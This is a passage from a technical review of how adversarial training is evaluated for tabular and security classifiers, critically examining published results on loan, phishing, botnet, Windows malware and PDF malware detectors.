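where θ stands for the model's parameters, L for its loss and E for the average over training rows x with labels y. The attack handles the inner maximum, and ordinary training on the rows it returns handles the outer minimum. When features depend on one another, the permitted set is

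S = {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_train and x + δ ⊨ Ω}.

For each batch of rows, the training program attacks the current model, computes the loss on the altered rows and updates the parameters. Each update changes the model slightly, so the program has to start the attack again for the next batch.

No practical attack on a neural network is guaranteed to find the altered rows that maximise the loss, so adversarial training lowers the loss on whatever rows its attack finds. The loss can fall because the model has learned to classify altered rows, or because its gradients no longer guide that attack to rows with high loss. The training log looks the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires testing the model with a different attack.

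### What to record about the training

An evaluation should name the attack used in training and give its number of iterations. Developers are tempted to use a weak attack because ten-step PGD adds ten gradient calculations to every update. *DeepTrust* (2025), a system for detecting Android malware, adapts a method by Shafahi and colleagues that needs less computation because it uses each gradient calculation both to update the model and to improve the perturbation. The features in *DeepTrust* are all 0 or 1, so the perturbation starts at zero and accumulates whole flips instead of small steps. A model trained this way may still be robust, but the evaluator should know that training used a light attack.

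The perturbation budget used in training can differ from the one used in testing. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* uses an L2 distance of 0.3 for the defence and 0.5 for the attack. The evaluator should test at both distances, because a model that fails at 0.5 may still have learned to resist attacks within 0.3, as the training intended. The result at 0.5 shows what happens when an attacker exceeds the budget the developer assumed.

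The constraints may apply in training, in testing or in both. A botnet detector trained without them will learn to flag impossible flows such as (120, 500, 50,000). This may use up capacity the model needs for real flows, but training on impossible flows sometimes also helps against real attacks.

Added data can matter as much as the attack used in training. Some developers mix synthetic rows with real ones, so two models labelled "adversarially trained" may differ only in their use of synthetic rows. The evaluator should record this, along with the share of each training batch that consists of adversarial examples.

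### The TabularBench experiments

The largest set of results comes from the 2024 benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues. They trained five neural-network designs (TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, STG and VIME) with and without adversarial training, on real data alone or combined with one of six kinds of synthetic data. That makes 14 training methods, the number Simonetto gives in his doctoral thesis. They report over 200 models in the benchmark's abstract and give robustness results for 270 in its appendix: 70 each for LCLD, URL and WiDS, and 60 for CTU.

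Five of the six kinds of synthetic data come from generators that learn the distribution of the training set. WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN each train one network to produce rows and another to score them. TVAE compresses rows and reconstructs them, and GOGGLE learns a graph of which features depend on which. These generators produced 100 synthetic rows for every real one. The sixth method, Cutmix, takes two rows of the same class and mixes half the features of each, which can easily break a dependency. For example, the flows (100, 500, 50,000) and (120, 440, 52,800) are both possible, but combining the connections from the second with the rest of the first gives (120, 500, 50,000), which is impossible because 120 × 500 is 60,000.

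Each training batch contained as many synthetic rows as real ones, and adversarial training attacked half of the rows of each kind. All testing used real rows from the critical class. The test attack was CAA, which combines a gradient attack with a genetic search, and its L2 budget was 0.5. Simonetto and colleagues do not state the attack or the budget used in training, a serious omission in a benchmark of this defence. The training budget was probably 0.3, because the study of foundation models, which shares three authors with the benchmark, uses a budget of 0.3 to follow "standardised benchmarks" and cites this one.

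The table shows robust accuracy on the critical class, in per cent, before and after adversarial training without synthetic data.

| Model | CTU | LCLD | Malware | URL | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 → 95.3 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 94.0 → 95.0 | 8.9 → 56.7 | 45.9 → 65.1 |
| RLN | 94.1 → 97.1 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 94.0 → 96.0 | 10.8 → 56.2 | 60.9 → 66.6 |
| VIME | 40.8 → 94.0 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 95.0 → 92.0 | 49.5 → 69.8 | 50.3 → 52.1 |
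| STG | 95.3 → 95.1 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 93.0 → 93.0 | 58.0 → 90.0 | 63.8 → 45.2 |
| TabNet | 0.0 → 0.2 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 97.0 → 99.0 | 11.0 → 91.8 | 5.3 → 58.4 |

For STG on WiDS, the table above uses the starting value of 63.8 from the benchmark's detailed results, which is close to the 63.6 that the foundation-model study measured. The benchmark's summary instead lists 50.3, the same value as in the adjacent VIME entry.

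In Simonetto and colleagues' results, adversarial training raised robust accuracy in 18 of 25 cases, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in five, although they write that it improved in all cases. Some of the falls are trivial, but STG lost 41.5 points on LCLD and 18.6 on WiDS. Some of the rises also need checking, because the adversarially trained TabNet models on URL and WiDS flag most inputs, including legitimate ones.

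The Malware column provides little evidence about the defence, because every model already withstood the attack before adversarial training and had almost no room to improve. The search may have failed because so many features are linked, so evaluators should run the checks for a broken attack before drawing any conclusion about malware detectors.

### Two ways to fail on LCLD

STG and VIME have similar robust accuracy on LCLD, 12.1 and 10.4 per cent respectively, but for different reasons. VIME still recognised 65.5 per cent of bad loans before the attack, so it works as a classifier, but adversarial training did not make it robust.

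After adversarial training, STG recognised only 15.6 per cent of the bad loans before any attack, down from 66.4 per cent with ordinary training. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy on the same rows, so this loss of clean accuracy accounts for most of the fall in robust accuracy. Of the bad loans that STG recognised before the attack, it still recognised 78 per cent afterwards, against 81 per cent with ordinary training.

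On the full test set, STG's accuracy rose from 64.6 to 78.8 per cent, but a model that approved every loan would score 80 per cent, because that share of the loans was repaid. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model rates a random bad loan as riskier than a random good one, fell only from 0.709 to 0.679. STG could still rank loans nearly as well as before, but its scores had shifted so that few loans crossed the cut-off.

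An evaluator who sees this pattern should reset the cut-off on validation data so that the adversarially trained and standard models reject the same share of good loans, then attack both again. The benchmark did not do this, so the 12.1 per cent figure for STG shows that the training procedure produced a badly calibrated model, but not that adversarial training makes STG easier to fool.

### Why another study gives STG 81.5 per cent

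The first version of *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, from 2025, reports 81.5 per cent for an adversarially trained STG on LCLD, almost seven times the benchmark's figure. That version gives each model's result under the training method that did best against CAA. The benchmark's results with CTGAN data suggest which method this was. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in per cent, for adversarially trained models.

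| LCLD | Benchmark, real data only | Benchmark, with CTGAN data | Foundation-model study, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 73.9 / 70.3 | 79.5 / 78.5 | 80.5 / 79.5 |
| RLN | 69.5 / 63.0 | 73.7 / 54.3 | 75.1 / 55.5 |
| VIME | 65.5 / 10.4 | 78.9 / 76.8 | 80.5 / 77.2 |
| STG | 15.6 / 12.1 | 82.0 / 81.2 | 82.6 / 81.5 |

The results for all four models in the last column are within 2 points of those in the CTGAN column, before and after the attack. The 81.5 per cent therefore almost certainly belongs to an STG trained on synthetic as well as real loans. The revised version of the study compares models trained on real data only and gives STG 13.4 per cent, close to the benchmark, although its introduction still has the old figure. Both numbers are correct, but "adversarially trained STG" does not fully describe either model. The higher figure also has a drawback, since the STG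 with CTGAN data rejects about 63 per cent of all loans.

### When synthetic data helps

The effect of synthetic data varied widely between models, even on the same dataset. On LCLD, all six generation methods raised VIME's robust accuracy from 10.4 per cent to at least 52.9, but five of them lowered RLN's, to as little as 32.0 per cent with GOGGLE. On URL, CTGAN data raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy from 56.7 to 66.0 per cent but lowered STG's from 90.0 to 79.8.

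Without adversarial training, synthetic data did not help most models on LCLD. Whatever the generator, robust accuracy stayed below 1 per cent for RLN and at 2 per cent or less for VIME. Simonetto and colleagues report that ordinary training with synthetic data can beat adversarial training without synthetic data, and cite GOGGLE and CTGAN on URL as examples. But in their detailed results, no model design does better with GOGGLE data than with adversarial training. TabNet does better with CTGAN or WGAN data, but both of the resulting models mislabel over half of the legitimate addresses.

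They also call Cutmix the best method in 7 of 20 combinations of data and design. The detailed results don't support this for adversarially trained models, because in all 20 combinations some other choice of training data gives higher robust accuracy against CAA. The detailed results for the dataset and model in question are therefore a better guide to choosing a generator. These results date from June 2024, and the benchmark's public leaderboard accepts new models, so a new defence needs to be compared with whichever model leads at the time.

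The team couldn't explain why some training runs collapsed. They used three statistical tests and a detector for unusual rows to compare loans generated by WGAN, which had led to collapsed models, with loans from TableGAN and CTGAN. They found nothing distinctive about the WGAN loans. An evaluator therefore can't screen synthetic data in advance and has to check the trained model, starting with its performance on clean examples of both classes.

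### Unconstrained tests before and after training

The benchmark also ran attacks that ignore the domain constraints and counted the invalid rows they produced as failed attacks. On URL, the models without adversarial training rank very differently under the two kinds of attack. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent.

| URL | Ordinary training, unconstrained attack | Ordinary training, constrained attack | Adversarial training, unconstrained attack | Adversarial training, constrained attack |
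|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 90.1 | 10.8 | 56.6 | 56.2 |
| TabTransformer | 82.5 | 8.9 | 57.8 | 56.7 |
| STG | 59.6 | 58.0 | 90.3 | 90.0 |
| VIME | 53.3 | 49.5 | 72.7 | 69.8 |
| TabNet | 29.9 | 11.0 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

Anyone using the unconstrained test to choose among the models without adversarial training would pick RLN, even though an attack that respects the constraints succeeds on nearly 90 per cent of its phishing rows. Adversarial training raises RLN's robustness to the constrained attack fivefold, but the unconstrained test makes the training look harmful because RLN's score on it drops from 90.1 to 56.6 per cent.

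After adversarial training, the unconstrained and constrained attacks give nearly the same robust accuracy on URL. The gap is larger on other datasets, such as WiDS, where the adversarially trained RLN has a robust accuracy of 77.3 per cent under the unconstrained attack and 66.6 per cent under the constrained one. On LCLD, the unconstrained attack never succeeded against the five architectures with ordinary training, so their robust accuracy under that attack equalled their clean accuracy.

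The benchmark's conclusion that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated under ordinary training is too general. The correlation of 0.15 on LCLD could be due to chance, but the correlation of 0.62 on WiDS is very unlikely to be. Even the WiDS correlation would be a poor basis for choosing a model, and nobody can know in advance whether a new dataset will behave like WiDS or LCLD.

Simonetto and colleagues also found that the correlation between clean and robust accuracy was higher after adversarial training, rising from 0.15 to 0.76 on LCLD. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because clean accuracy caps robust accuracy, and when training has closed most of the gap between the two, a model with low clean accuracy must also have low robust accuracy. The correlation does not justify inferring robustness from clean accuracy without running the attack.

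### Stronger attacks on the trained models

To test whether the gains would last, Simonetto and colleagues varied the attack budget from 0.25 to 5, the gradient iterations from 5 to 100 and the search generations from 50 to 1,000. For each model design, they compared the best model trained with synthetic data to the one trained only on real data. On URL, the best defences remained effective against longer attacks. VIME, RLN and TabTransformer kept an advantage when trained with synthetic data.

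At the largest budget, a distance of 5, TabNet trained on real data alone fell to zero on URL, but TabNet trained with synthetic data stayed above 40 per cent. The second result is odd because, after rescaling, a distance of 5 is enough to move 25 of the 63 features across their whole range. An attacker with that much freedom should usually be able to make a phishing page pass for a legitimate one, unless the model relies on features the attacker can't change, such as search ranking. The search may instead have missed successful attacks in the larger space, as CAA seems to have done on LCLD, where measured robustness rose with the budget. Copying the changeable values from legitimate pages into the phishing pages that survived the attack would help to show which explanation is right.

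### Foundation models and hardened context

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tests two models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, that work differently from the benchmark's networks. Their developers pre-train them once, largely on synthetic tables. To classify a loan, the user supplies that loan with a set of labelled loans as context, and the model, whose weights stay fixed, predicts the loan's class. The experiments used at most 10,000 context rows and excluded CTU and Malware because the models accept no more than 500 features.

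Undefended, both did badly on LCLD. In the revised study's tables, CAA cut TabPFNv2 from 59.7 to 9.0 per cent and TabICL from 59.6 to 10.2. (The paper's text also gives 8.5 and 9.9 for TabPFNv2.)

Because predictions depend on the context as well as the weights, a defender can change either. Adversarial fine-tuning keeps the context fixed and trains the weights with the usual objective. Adversarial in-context learning leaves the weights alone and alters the context rows C instead:

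min over δ\* of E[ max over δ of L(h(x + δ | C + δ\*, θ), y) ].

Here, h is the model, δ is the attacker's change to the test row, and δ\* is the defender's change to the context. The researchers approximate this as follows.

1. Divide the context into five parts.
2. Treat one part as test rows and attack them, using the other four as context.
3. Put the attacked rows back into the context with their correct labels.
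4. Do the same for each part in turn, then divide the context afresh and repeat, for up to 20 rounds.

Every attack starts from the clean version of a row, so the total change never exceeds the budget of 0.3. The finished context contains examples of disguised bad loans labelled as bad. The paper includes a proof that the procedure converges under five assumptions, but a converged context may not be robust.

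Each cell gives two robust accuracies in per cent, the first under CAPGD (the gradient part of CAA) and the second under full CAA, both at a budget of 0.5.

| Model | What the defence changes | Training attack | LCLD | URL | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | nothing | none | 22.4 / 9.0 | 47.6 / 25.2 | 49.2 / 30.8 |
| TabPFNv2 | weights | CPGD | 22.3 / 12.8 | 53.2 / 31.8 | 34.2 / 25.7 |
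| TabPFNv2 | weights | CAA | 20.6 / 12.0 | 51.1 / 31.2 | 38.2 / 31.1 |
| TabPFNv2 | context | CAPGD | 42.0 / 14.7 | 94.7 / 25.9 | 63.7 / 42.5 |
| TabPFNv2 | context | CAA | 49.3 / 41.2 | 96.1 / 69.4 | 65.7 / 51.5 |
| TabICL | nothing | none | 18.5 / 10.2 | 82.9 / 20.2 | 38.2 / 30.5 |
| TabICL | weights | CPGD | 18.4 / 4.3 | 84.8 / 16.8 | 35.2 / 14.8 |
| TabICL | weights | CAA | 22.6 / 20.4 | 80.3 / 22.6 | 44.1 / 32.2 |
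| TabICL | context | CAPGD | 47.1 / 20.8 | 95.8 / 31.0 | 55.5 / 50.3 |
| TabICL | context | CAA | 51.2 / 39.6 | 97.0 / 75.6 | 60.0 / 54.7 |

The table's clearest warning against testing only with the training attack is the row for TabPFNv2 with a context hardened against CAPGD. On URL, this model scores 94.7 per cent under CAPGD, twice the undefended figure. Under CAA it scores 25.9 per cent, the same as without the defence, so the hardening helped only against the attack used in training.

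Hardening the context against CAA gave the best result in all six comparisons. The AUC on unaltered data fell by at most 0.4 points out of 100, so the gain did not come from moving the cut-off. Fine-tuning the weights helped much less, and with CPGD it made the model weaker in four of the six comparisons. The researchers suggest that these models rely more on their context than on their weights for new tasks.

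However, the best defence was trained on the same attack used to test it, so the evaluation needs at least one attack of another kind. The study already contains a candidate. In the study's first version, loans crafted to fool VIME reduced the undefended TabPFNv2 to 5.5 per cent on LCLD, compared with 7.5 per cent under a direct CAA attack. The same loans reduced TabICL to 10.3 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent under the direct attack. CAA is therefore not the strongest known attack on these models, but the tables for the hardened versions include only CAPGD and CAA. Adding results for loans crafted on VIME would take little extra work.

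When the context has been hardened, the evaluator also has to decide whether the attacker can see it, including the altered rows. On LCLD, attackers left TabPFNv2 with 9.2 per cent when they had its exact context, 32.6 per cent when they had another sample of loans from the same source, and 46.0 per cent when they had only a tenth of the context. It is safer to assume that the attacker can see the context, because it is a file that someone may copy.

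The comparison between the hardened foundation models and conventional ones depends on the baseline. The revised study compares them with networks trained adversarially on real data, and describes them as competitive and more consistent across datasets. On LCLD, they score 41.2 and 39.6 per cent, above VIME, STG and TabNet but below TabTransformer, at 69.9. They trail all but TabNet on that dataset when compared with the first version's networks, which used CTGAN data. Both versions report that the most robust conventional models are still ahead.

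### Mild attacks and missing baselines

Some recent studies test adversarial training with attacks that do little damage to undefended models, which limits how much improvement a defence can show. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) attacked three models of peer-to-peer loans, changing only the features that an applicant can alter. PGD lowered the AUC of undefended logistic regression from 0.904 to 0.862, so even a perfect defence could recover only 0.042.

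Such a small drop may mean that the models are fairly safe, but other results in the study suggest that the attacks were weak. FGSM takes a single gradient step and PGD takes many, yet they did almost identical damage to all three models. This is suspicious for the neural network and the transformer, though natural for logistic regression, where the best direction never changes. Salt-and-pepper noise, which pushes randomly chosen features to extreme values, reduced the AUC of the neural network and the transformer more than PGD did. Noise can move an input further than a gradient attack with a tight budget, so the comparison may not be fair. Still, an evaluator who finds that noise does more harm than PGD should fix the gradient attack before using it to measure any defence. The team found that its results were stable under cross-validation, but this doesn't rule out a weak attack, which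 would be equally weak on every fold.

A test of adversarial training also needs to show that the training improves robustness more than switching to a different type of model would. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used CaFA, the attack with mined constraints, to compare a neural network with kernel machines, which classify a row by its similarity to the training rows. The kernel machines were more robust on the phishing and bank data. The network was clearly more robust on the census data, and the researchers don't yet know why.

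Their accuracies cover only the rows for which the attack produced a valid example. Suppose an attack on 1,000 rows returns 400 valid examples, of which 300 fool the model. The robust accuracy is then 25 per cent, but it would be 70 per cent under the benchmark's rule, which counts the other 600 rows as correctly classified. The share of valid rows can also differ between models, so one model may look more robust only because its accuracy covers easier rows.

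### Robust training for trees

Tree ensembles remain the usual choice for tabular data, and without a defence they are no safer than neural networks. In the first version of *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, CAA cut the accuracy of XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, from 67.9 to 10.3 per cent on LCLD and from 97.4 to 16.3 per cent on URL. The accuracy of a random forest fell from 64.6 to 27.5 per cent on LCLD and from 95.9 to 48.3 per cent on URL. Trees have no gradients, so these drops came entirely from CAA's genetic search.

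The lack of gradients also means that developers can't train trees with the usual adversarial training loop. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) introduced an early alternative called adversarial boosting. Boosting builds a model one tree at a time, with each tree correcting the errors of those before it. Adversarial boosting attacks the model at every round and adds the successful evasions to the training set for the next tree. On a digit-recognition task, it hardened the model without reducing its accuracy.

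Later methods change how a tree's splits are chosen. Suppose each legitimate flow in a training set has 43,000 bytes and each botnet flow has 50,000. Ordinary training might put the split halfway, at 46,500, and a botnet operator who can trim flows to 44,000 bytes would then evade detection. Robust training evaluates each possible split as if the attacker had moved every botnet flow to the more harmful side, wherever that is possible. It would therefore choose a split such as 43,500 over 46,500, because the operator can't trim any botnet flow below 43,500.

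In *TREANT*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) combine this idea, which they call robust splitting, with a condition called attack invariance. The condition rules out splits deeper in the tree that could enable an attack the earlier calculation had not allowed for. On three public datasets, they report trees that were accurate, nearly insensitive to evasion and better than those from earlier methods.

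*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) lets the permitted change differ between features, so that the trees are most robust to changes in the features that are easiest for an attacker to change. On four benchmark datasets, attackers needed changes that were on average 1.25 times as large as those needed against an earlier robust method by Chen and colleagues. Both methods used the same number of trees and the same depth, so the gain didn't come from a bigger model. The gain was small on one dataset, where the task was to tell two handwritten digits apart.

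These experiments have an advantage over everything above because the test attack was optimal. Kantchelian and colleagues had shown how to write the search for an adversarial example as a mixed-integer program, which standard solvers can solve exactly. Yes-or-no variables record which side of each threshold the altered row falls on and which leaf it reaches in every tree. The solver then finds the smallest change that flips the ensemble's decision. If it finishes, the evaluator knows that no smaller change would work. The drawback is that the problem grows with the number and depth of the trees, so it takes longer to solve.

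The average smallest change can still mislead. Suppose one model has smallest changes of 0.1 and 0.9 on two rows, and another has 0.4 on both. The first model has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.4, but at a budget of 0.3 it withstands the attack on only one row, while the second withstands it on both. The evaluator already has the smallest change for every row, so they can report the share of rows whose smallest change exceeds each budget without running more attacks.

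The solver also accepts domain constraints if they are linear, such as the rule that total debt equals mortgage debt plus card debt. The rule that total bytes = connections × bytes per connection is not linear, but the evaluator can make it linear by replacing these features and their thresholds with logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. This doesn't change the tree's decisions, because trees only compare values with thresholds. The distance then measures proportional changes, and the evaluator must still check that the number of connections is whole.

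Robust splitting has no such remedy when it sets a separate range for each feature. If connections and total bytes vary independently, training covers flows that could not exist as well as those that could. The 1.25-fold gain was also measured under a norm that ignores feature dependencies, so it can't replace a constrained test on loans or network traffic.

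## Whether training on unrealistic examples stops realistic attacks

Adversarial training needs many more adversarial examples than testing does, so the time taken to make each one matters more. At the speeds that Dyrmishi and colleagues measured for malware in 2022, unconstrained PGD takes three seconds to produce 1,500 training examples, while AIMED takes 19 hours. AIMED is a genetic search that edits Windows program files and runs them in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, to check that they still work. Across the study's three applications (text, botnet traffic and malware), the realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long as the unrealistic ones.

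Unrealistic examples take little compute to generate, so developers may train on them in the hope that the model will also withstand realistic attacks. In the study, this worked completely for botnet detection, partly for text classification and not at all for malware detection.

### Results for text, botnets and malware

The text models were copies of DistilBERT, a small language model, trained to sort film reviews, offensive tweets or news stories. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, changes characters, for example turning "poorly" into "pKorly". The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. A proofreading program caught 87.4 per cent of the successful DeepWordBug examples but only 7.3 per cent of TextFooler's. Each model had one epoch (a pass through the training data) of ordinary training and four on adversarial examples. The team then attacked the models with TextFooler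 and with PWWS, another synonym attack.

For botnets, the team trained neural networks on traffic from the Neris, Rbot and Virut families in the CTU data. The training examples came from either PGD or FENCE, the attack that moves dependent features together. All of the FENCE examples satisfied the written constraints, and none of the PGD examples did. Training used five attack steps per example, and testing used 100.

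The malware detector was a random forest trained on part of a collection of 17,584 program files. Dyrmishi and colleagues added adversarial examples made from 1,500 malicious files to its training data and retrained it once. They did this separately with PGD, AIMED and two versions of MoEvA2 (the genetic search on feature values), one of which obeyed the constraints.

The table gives the percentage robust accuracy against the realistic attack. "Cheap" means DeepWordBug for text and PGD for the rest. "Realistic" means TextFooler, FENCE or AIMED.

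| Data | Attack in the test | Ordinary training | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.22 | 19.57 | 27.51 |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.45 | 28.01 | 44.95 |
| News stories | TextFooler | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| News stories | PWWS | 32.37 | 39.87 | 45.72 |
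| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

The gains are easier to compare as a share of what realistic training achieves:

g = (R_cheap − R_ordinary) / (R_realistic − R_ordinary),

where each R is a robust accuracy from the same row. For film reviews under TextFooler, g is (9.34 − 5.49) / (17.72 − 5.49), or 31 per cent. For the six text rows it ranges from 12 to 56 per cent. It is 100 per cent for every botnet and 3 per cent for malware.

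Retraining the forest on constrained MoEvA2 examples gave a score of 75.75 per cent, and unconstrained examples gave 75.35, both slightly below the original 76.25. All of these differences are too small to interpret. The attacks started from the 1,069 malicious files that the original forest detected correctly, so the 0.58-point gain from PGD amounts to about six files. Constrained MoEvA2 was nearly as slow as AIMED. All of its examples obeyed the written rules, but that was not enough to make them useful for training.

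Generating more unrealistic examples did not help either. Four times as many malware examples left the forest's robust accuracy flat, and extending the text training from five epochs to 20 never matched the robustness achieved by TextFooler training. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement at a small scale, they will bring none at a larger one. The experiments support this only up to a fourfold increase, but they give a developer little reason to generate more examples with the same attack.

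### How far to trust the botnet result

The Neris botnet provides the strongest evidence in favour of training on unrealistic examples. FENCE always evaded the ordinary detector but never evaded the PGD-trained one, and PGD training lowered the AUC only slightly, from 97.5 to 97.3 out of 100. PGD training also preserved the AUC better than FENCE training on all three botnets.

The Rbot results are much weaker evidence. The ordinary detector had an AUC of only 63.5, where guessing gives 50, so it could hardly tell botnet traffic from normal traffic. A detector can also reach 100 per cent on attacked botnet rows by flagging nearly everything. The AUC would not show this because it does not depend on the cut-off, and the paper gives no false-alarm rates. Botnet traffic makes up less than 1 per cent of the data, so even a small rise in the false-alarm rate could make false alarms far outnumber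 correct ones.

All three botnet tests used only FENCE, an attack that depends on gradients. Training against PGD may have made those gradients uninformative without removing the valid evasions. A genetic search would help to test this, and there is reason to expect a different result from it. In the benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues, gradient attacks failed on the CTU data, but a combined attack that included a genetic search reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained TabNet to 0.2 per cent. The model and training procedure differed from those in the Neris test, so this doesn't refute the Neris result, but it shows that adversarial training on botnet data can fail almost completely against a search that doesn't need gradients.

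FENCE is also only loosely realistic. Its rows satisfy the written constraints, and Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that they can always be converted back into traffic, but they did not build that traffic or check that a botnet could use it. The botnet experiments therefore show that training on invalid examples can protect against valid ones, but only the malware experiment tested real objects that still worked.

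### Direction, distance and features

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared unrealistic adversarial examples with realistic ones to explain why the cases differ. They propose that training on unrealistic examples protects a model when those examples move in the same direction as realistic ones, travel a similar distance and change the same features.

They measure direction by cosine similarity. For two lists of changes a and b,

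cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The result is 1 if the changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose that after rescaling, one attack raises a botnet's connections by 0.2 and another raises both connections and total bytes by 0.2. Their similarity is 0.04 / (0.2 × 0.283), or about 0.71.

They measure what they call aggressiveness, which is the distance from the original example to the altered one, divided by the distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class. A value of 0.5 means that the attack moved the example by half the distance to that neighbour. The last column below gives g for the same attack as the cosine.

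| Data and cheap attack | Cosine with realistic attack | Aggressiveness, cheap | Aggressiveness, realistic | g (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris, PGD | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100 |
| Rbot, PGD | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100 |
| Virut, PGD | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100 |
| Film reviews, DeepWordBug | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31 |
| Offensive tweets, DeepWordBug | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24 |
| Malware, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3 |
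| Malware, constrained MoEvA2 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | −3 |

Malware differs from text and botnets on these measures, as the explanation predicts, but the measures don't separate text from botnets. The cosines for text, 0.89 and 0.92, lie within the range for botnets, and the distances match far better for text than for Neris or Virut, where FENCE moved about four times as far as PGD. On these figures, training on unrealistic examples should have worked at least as well for text as for botnets, yet it gave less than a third of the benefit.

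Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that the text result also arises because TextFooler's examples cover more of the space. Their spread score is 71.7 per cent higher than DeepWordBug's for positive film reviews, but the difference is only 6 per cent for inoffensive tweets. The score sums distances from the centre without dividing by the number of examples, so an attack that succeeds more often will tend to score higher even if its examples are no more scattered.

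The malware figures are also questionable because PGD and MoEvA2 have the same average cosine with AIMED (0.39) and the same spread (0.17), even though PGD altered almost every feature and MoEvA2 altered only those that describe byte frequencies. The match would make sense if the calculation compared the altered rows instead of the changes made to them. PGD and MoEvA2 barely move a row, so their altered rows would be almost identical to the original and to each other. In that case, 0.39 mostly reflects how far AIMED moves a file, and we can learn little from it about direction.

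The paper also lists a standard deviation of 629.34 for MoEvA2's aggressiveness and zero for AIMED's. Distances can't be negative, so 1,500 of them can't average 0.02 and vary that much. The two standard deviations are probably swapped. If so, a few extreme files dominate AIMED's average of 42.26, and a median would describe the typical file better.

The comparison of features is more persuasive. In Neris, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443, and FENCE significantly changed only one other feature. A model that learns to withstand easy changes to that count can withstand most of what FENCE does. AIMED changed 266 features in every file, including byte frequencies and features in the first half of the list, which mostly describes the functions that a program imports. MoEvA2 changed only byte frequencies, so the forest could not have learned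 anything about altered imports from its examples.

How the team made the malware examples could also explain part of the failure. A random forest has no gradients, so the team ran PGD against a separate neural network, and some of the resulting examples may never have fooled the forest. The changes were tiny, and the team generated the examples once instead of renewing them as the model changed. In *From Testing to Defenses*, a 2025 blog post about the study, a team member warns that each application used one model design, one training method and one set of features. The post recommends the wider range of settings in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, a study of Android malware by Bostani and colleagues.

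An evaluator could test this explanation directly by changing one property of PGD at a time. They could limit it to the features that AIMED modifies, then allow it larger perturbations, and check whether either change makes the forest more robust. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest guiding attacks that need little compute in this way, but leave it to future work.

### Near-perfect malware scores elsewhere

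In the benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues, neural networks with ordinary training kept 93 to 97 per cent robust accuracy on Windows malware described by the same number of features, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues measured 76.25 per cent for their forest. One possible reason is that forests are easier to evade than these networks. In 2021, a constrained genetic search on feature values evaded a malware forest on 39.3 per cent of rows.

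The attacks also differ: the benchmark changes feature values within an L2 distance of 0.5, while AIMED edits files without such a limit. AIMED's largest changes went far beyond those of PGD, so some of the files that evaded detection may lie outside the region that the benchmark searches. A network can be perfectly robust within that region and still miss them. Running AIMED against the benchmark's networks would show how much of the gap comes from the model. Until someone does, the high scores are evidence about small changes to feature values and shouldn't reassure anyone who expects attackers to edit files.

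### Features that the attacker has to keep

In one study of PDF malware, training on unrealistic examples worked once the researchers added a small amount of domain knowledge. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, hardened four detectors against EvadeML, a genetic search that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF and uses a sandbox to check that the result still behaves maliciously.

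Their cheap attack works on feature values. Starting from a malicious row m, it looks for a row x that minimises

f(x) + λ Σ (xᵢ − mᵢ)²,

where f is the detector's maliciousness score. With yes-or-no features, each change costs λ. At λ = 0.005, changing 100 features adds 0.5 to the total, so the attack does it only if the score falls by more than that. The search continues past the decision boundary to find the most harmless-looking row it can afford. The PGD attack that Dyrmishi and colleagues used on botnets stops as soon as the prediction changes.

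Tong and colleagues then held fixed what they call conserved features, which the attacker cannot change individually without disabling the malware. If S is the set of these features, the search has to satisfy xᵢ = mᵢ for every i in S. One example records the path to a script that runs when someone opens the document. A domain constraint holds for every real input, but this condition does not, because a PDF without that script can exist and may be harmless. The rules given to MoEvA2 described possible files, and most of those rules would not have stopped it from producing the features of malware that no longer works.

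The sets of conserved features were small, with eight of 6,087 features for the SL2013 detector and seven of 961 for its successor, Hidost. Both detectors use the document's structure, while PDFRate uses its content. The table shows the percentage of 100 malicious PDFs for which EvadeML failed.

| Detector | Ordinary training | Trained on working PDFs | Trained on feature rows | Feature rows with conserved features fixed |
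|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
| Hidost | 2 | 98 | 70 | 100 |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2 | 96 | 100 | not defined |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100 | not needed | 100 | 100 |

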